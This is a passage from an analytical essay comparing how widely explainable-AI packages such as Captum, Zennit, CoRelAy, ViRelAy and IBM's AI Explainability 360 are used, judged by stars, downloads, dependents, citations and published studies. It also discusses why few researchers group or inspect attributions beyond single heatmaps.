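Automated tests inflate the count too, because they often reinstall every package. A project that runs its tests five times a day on four versions of Python can add 600 downloads a month. But a laboratory may download a package once and use it for years, or get it from another source. Anaconda, for example, lists about 147,500 downloads of Captum from conda-forge, which PyPI's figures leave out.

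Catalogues can also present old figures as current. In June 2025, code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, a French government listing, showed 228,803 downloads of Captum for "last month". In August 2026, code.gouv.fr still showed that number and listed Captum's latest release as more than two years old, although version 0.9.0 had come out that April. The count is probably from before spring 2025, because the June 2025 copy did not include that spring's release.

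Dependent packages are published packages that need another package to run. They are better evidence of use than stars, because someone has built something on the software. But counting them misses the scripts and notebooks where scientists do much of their work. The count also suits libraries better than applications such as ViRelAy, which people run but rarely build on. It can also miss researchers who use Zennit without having chosen it, because Quantus can call attribution methods from Captum and Zennit.

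Users of Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy are all asked to cite the same paper, so a citation doesn't show which of the packages someone used. It could come from someone who made one heatmap with Zennit, someone who used all three packages on a million images, or someone who only mentioned the software as related work.

### Attribution, grouping and inspection compared

The figures below come mainly from Ecosyste.ms' listings for *zennit*, *corelay*, *virelay* and *github.com/pytorch/captum*. The Quantus figure comes from Peter and colleagues, and the zennit-crp figure comes from RepositoryStats' *rachtibat / zennit-crp*. The figures for Captum's downloads and dependent packages are the old French figures.

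| Package | Main purpose | Date of star count | Stars | Downloads in a month | Dependent packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Attribution | About August 2025 | 5,416 | 228,803 | 51 |
| Zennit | Attribution | April 2025 | 217 | 1,805 | 4 |
| Quantus | Checking attributions | December 2025 | 631 | – | – |
| zennit-crp | Attribution by concept | February 2025 | 123 | – | – |
| CoRelAy | Grouping | August 2025 | 28 | 379 | 0 |
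| ViRelAy | Inspection | About September 2025 | 27 | 44 | 0 |

Zennit had about eight times as many stars as CoRelAy or ViRelAy, nearly five times as many downloads as CoRelAy, and 41 times as many downloads as ViRelAy. The same team developed all three and presented them in the same paper, so differences in publicity are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Captum's much higher figures are harder to compare with Zennit's because Captum covers more methods.

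Interest in Zennit grew slowly, from 178 stars in spring 2024 (Ecosyste.ms' *chr5tphr / zennit*) to 217 on 2 April 2025 (Ecosyste.ms' *Zennit*). But star counts this low are normal for research software. With 209 stars in about March 2025, Zennit ranked above 71% of the 616,225 projects tracked in RepositoryStats' *chr5tphr / zennit*.

The problem reports are better evidence of use than the stars. In the year before the listing, one person opened all 45 of ViRelAy's issues (reports of faults or suggestions for improvement) and proposed all 30 changes to its code. CoRelAy's 17 issues and 16 code changes also came from one person. In ViRelAy's whole history, only one issue came from anyone other than two of its developers. Software with many active users normally attracts questions and complaints from strangers, so ViRelAy probably had few active users.

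Scientists may still group explanations often, since they can cluster attributions with scikit-learn and look at the results in a notebook without affecting any of these figures. Finding out how often they do this requires looking at published studies.

### What published studies do with attributions

Anders and colleagues cite 11 works that used their packages. Only two apply them outside machine learning, one in histopathology (the study of diseased tissue under a microscope) and one in clinical gait analysis (the study of how patients walk). The other nine are about machine learning. One uses relevance to decide which units to freeze, so that a network doesn't forget an old task while learning a new one. Another uses it in quantisation, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits. In work like this, a program can pass the attributions straight to another algorithm, so nobody needs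 to group or look at them.

The list also includes the search for suspicious cues in ImageNet. Several of the packages' developers carried out that search, so it provides little evidence about whether other scientists find the whole sequence from attribution to intervention practical.

Independent examples range from the Alzheimer's study, which clustered its heatmaps, to VitrAI, with its seven photographs of cars. A few examples can't show which approach is more common. To find out, someone would have to pick perhaps 100 applied papers at random from those that use attribution software, and record how many samples each one explained and whether it grouped the explanations, counted the groups and tested a cue. If 10 of the 100 grouped their explanations, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 5% to 18%.

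### Female and male voices

A demonstration by Peter and colleagues produced an informative explanation but stopped at the first stage. They trained a network to distinguish female from male speakers using 1,200 recordings of the word "nine" from AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits. The network classified every test recording correctly. They then explained its predictions with DFT-LRP in SIGN-XAI-2.

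DFT-LRP divides relevance among frequencies as well as points in time. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes each point in a signal as a sum of contributions from waves of different frequencies. LRP can then divide the point's relevance among these waves as it would among the inputs of a unit.

Suppose a signal has only two values, 5 and 1. It consists of a constant part of 3 and an alternating part of 2, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 2 = 1. If the first value has a relevance of 10, the basic rule gives 6 to the constant part and 4 to the alternating part. If the second has a relevance of 1, the rule gives them 3 and −2. In total, the constant part gets 9 and the alternating part gets 2. The sum is still 11, but the relevance is now assigned to patterns in the signal instead of moments in time.

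In the voice recordings, relevance over time was scattered across peaks throughout the recording, and the researchers learned little from it. Relevance by frequency was highest within the usual pitch range for the speaker's sex, which is 165 to 255 hertz for women and 90 to 155 hertz for men. The network had apparently learned to use the pitch of the voice.

However, the researchers showed this for only one woman and one man. Even if they had picked the two recordings at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of recordings that fit the pattern would extend down to about 16%. The network might use pitch for most speakers and something else for women with low voices. A short program could have counted how often the highest relevance fell in the expected range across the roughly 200 test recordings. The exceptions would then have been the obvious recordings to cluster.

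The demonstration was meant to illustrate a method, so it is not a failed audit. The same researchers did analyse hundreds of electrocardiograms when they compared software packages.

### A search for time-series software

Peter and colleagues also looked for software that can explain models of time series, such as heart signals and sound. On 5 December 2025, they ran five searches on GitHub and got 750 entries. Removing duplicates left 589. They dropped every project with both fewer than four stars and fewer than four forks (users' own copies of the code), which left 115.

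That filter removed 474 projects, or 80% of the total, so most of the software in this search had attracted almost no visible interest. The filter can also remove good new packages. XTSC-Bench passed with four stars and no forks, but would have been excluded with one star fewer.

The researchers checked the remaining 115 projects by hand. To qualify, a project had to claim to support time series, offer a minimum number of explanation methods or metrics, come as a Python package that users could install, and have either a publication or adequate instructions. Only six qualified. Many of the other 109 were probably written for other kinds of data, since two of the five searches didn't mention time series.

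Six is still more than in 2022, when a survey by Le and colleagues found only one package that explicitly supported time series. But the six overlap considerably. XTSC-Bench builds on two of the others, TSInterpret and Quantus, and tsCaptum wraps Captum. Together, the six packages contain 51 explanation methods, of which 16 were designed for time series and only one, DFT-LRP, works with frequencies.

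The comparison covers explanation methods, evaluation metrics and test datasets, but has no category for grouping explanations. Time-series researchers looking for prediction strategies would probably have to compute attributions with one of these packages and write the rest of the code themselves.

### Small models and open tools

In research on language models, the concern is more about which models people study than whether they group explanations. Sawant and Krejčí's 2026 scoping review maps the field without grading the quality of each study. They recorded whether each work had an open implementation and how large its models were, but they don't report totals for either, so readers can't tell from the review what share of the field publishes its code. They conclude that most detailed circuit analyses have used small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks.

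Some researchers call TransformerLens a key practical tool and note that it reduces the need for large-scale computing. This benefits small laboratories, but it may also help explain why GPT-2 appears in so many studies. GPT-2 is easy to load and its circuits are well known, which makes it convenient for testing a method. As a result, there may be many studies of GPT-2 and few of the models that people use every day.

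Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. Sawant and Krejčí describe a method that traces information through a model in about 5 seconds for 50 prompts of the "Mary and John" task, compared with 8 minutes for the older method ACDC. At those rates, 10,000 prompts would take about 17 minutes instead of 27 hours. They also describe a program that searches large collections of text, uses clustering to find narrow behaviours of a model, and produces a circuit for each. Users don't have to add the clustering themselves.

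### What IBM reported about AI Explainability 360

Companies were promoting explanation software well before most of these packages reached version 1.0. IBM released AI Explainability 360 in August 2019 and reviewed its impact two years later. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) describes a toolkit with ten explanation methods and two evaluation metrics. By 9 September 2021, the toolkit had 923 stars, 190 forks and 26,218 downloads.

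Which tool looks more popular again depends on the measure. AI Explainability 360 had over four times as many stars as Zennit had in 2025, but its downloads averaged about 1,050 a month, compared with 1,805 in a single month for Zennit. In the two weeks before IBM's count, AI Explainability 360's page had about 35 different visitors a day, while fewer than three people a day copied the code.

In one case study, a semiconductor manufacturer wanted to predict the quality of chips during etching and learn how to improve the process. Its engineers were comfortable with decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple questions. IBM's researchers used a method called ProfWeight, which weights each training example with the help of an accurate neural network and then retrains the tree. This improved the tree's performance by about 13%.

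The most important features included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. IBM's account includes no comparison with machines that kept the old settings, so other changes may have contributed. Even so, the engineers got a description of the whole process, acted on it and measured the result, which few studies based on heatmaps do.

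In September 2020, the toolkit became an incubator project of the LF AI & Data Foundation, which supports open-source AI software and had more than 50 member organisations. By 2021, IBM had also built the toolkit into its commercial product Cloud Pak for Data and based a paid explanation library on it, which gave the company a business reason to maintain it. Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy depend more heavily on a few researchers than the toolkit does.

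### Why few studies go beyond attribution

ViRelAy's restriction to images explains part of the low uptake. But it can't be the main reason for the gap, because CoRelAy isn't restricted to images and had only one more star.

Poor maintenance is a more convincing explanation. CoRelAy's code has been public since about the beginning of 2021, but 17 of its 18 issues date from the last year covered by the listing. A scientist who considered it in 2023 would have found little activity and no version 1.0. In an early count of code changes, only five people had contributed, and one of them had made about two thirds of the changes. Whatever its funding, progress on such a package can stop when one person changes jobs. If poor maintenance kept people away, the number of outside users should rise noticeably after 2025 in response to the new versions, though this is only a rough test.

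Effort probably matters more. Making a heatmap is quick, but an analyst using CoRelAy and ViRelAy must prepare the files, look through the clusters and design interventions, and may first have to install a C++ compiler. Researchers have little reason to do this if journals accept a few good heatmaps, and a third of the papers in the review by Nauta and colleagues relied on anecdotal evidence alone. Habit seems to play a role too, since counting the recordings in the voice example would have taken very little extra work.

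Doubts about the methods don't fit the pattern as well. Someone who distrusts attributions should avoid Captum as much as CoRelAy, yet researchers have adopted the attribution stage. Doubts about clustering explain the gap better. Delzer and Bender almost never got usable groups from automatic clustering, and other researchers may have had the same experience and not published it. In that case, more people have tried these tools than the literature suggests, and the tools work less well.

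A lack of interest in whole-dataset questions is probably not the reason, at least outside universities. The data science team at a large financial institution that asked IBM for training wanted to know which features mattered most to a model overall and whether similar inputs led to the same decision. A single heatmap can't answer either question. Arya and colleagues acknowledge that their toolkit inspired some of the team's questions, so good software may create part of the demand for such analysis. But people with these questions don't always need attributions. IBM's researchers won first place in a competition on home-loan data with a model of just two rules, each with three conditions. It was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind, and anyone could read its whole strategy in the rules.
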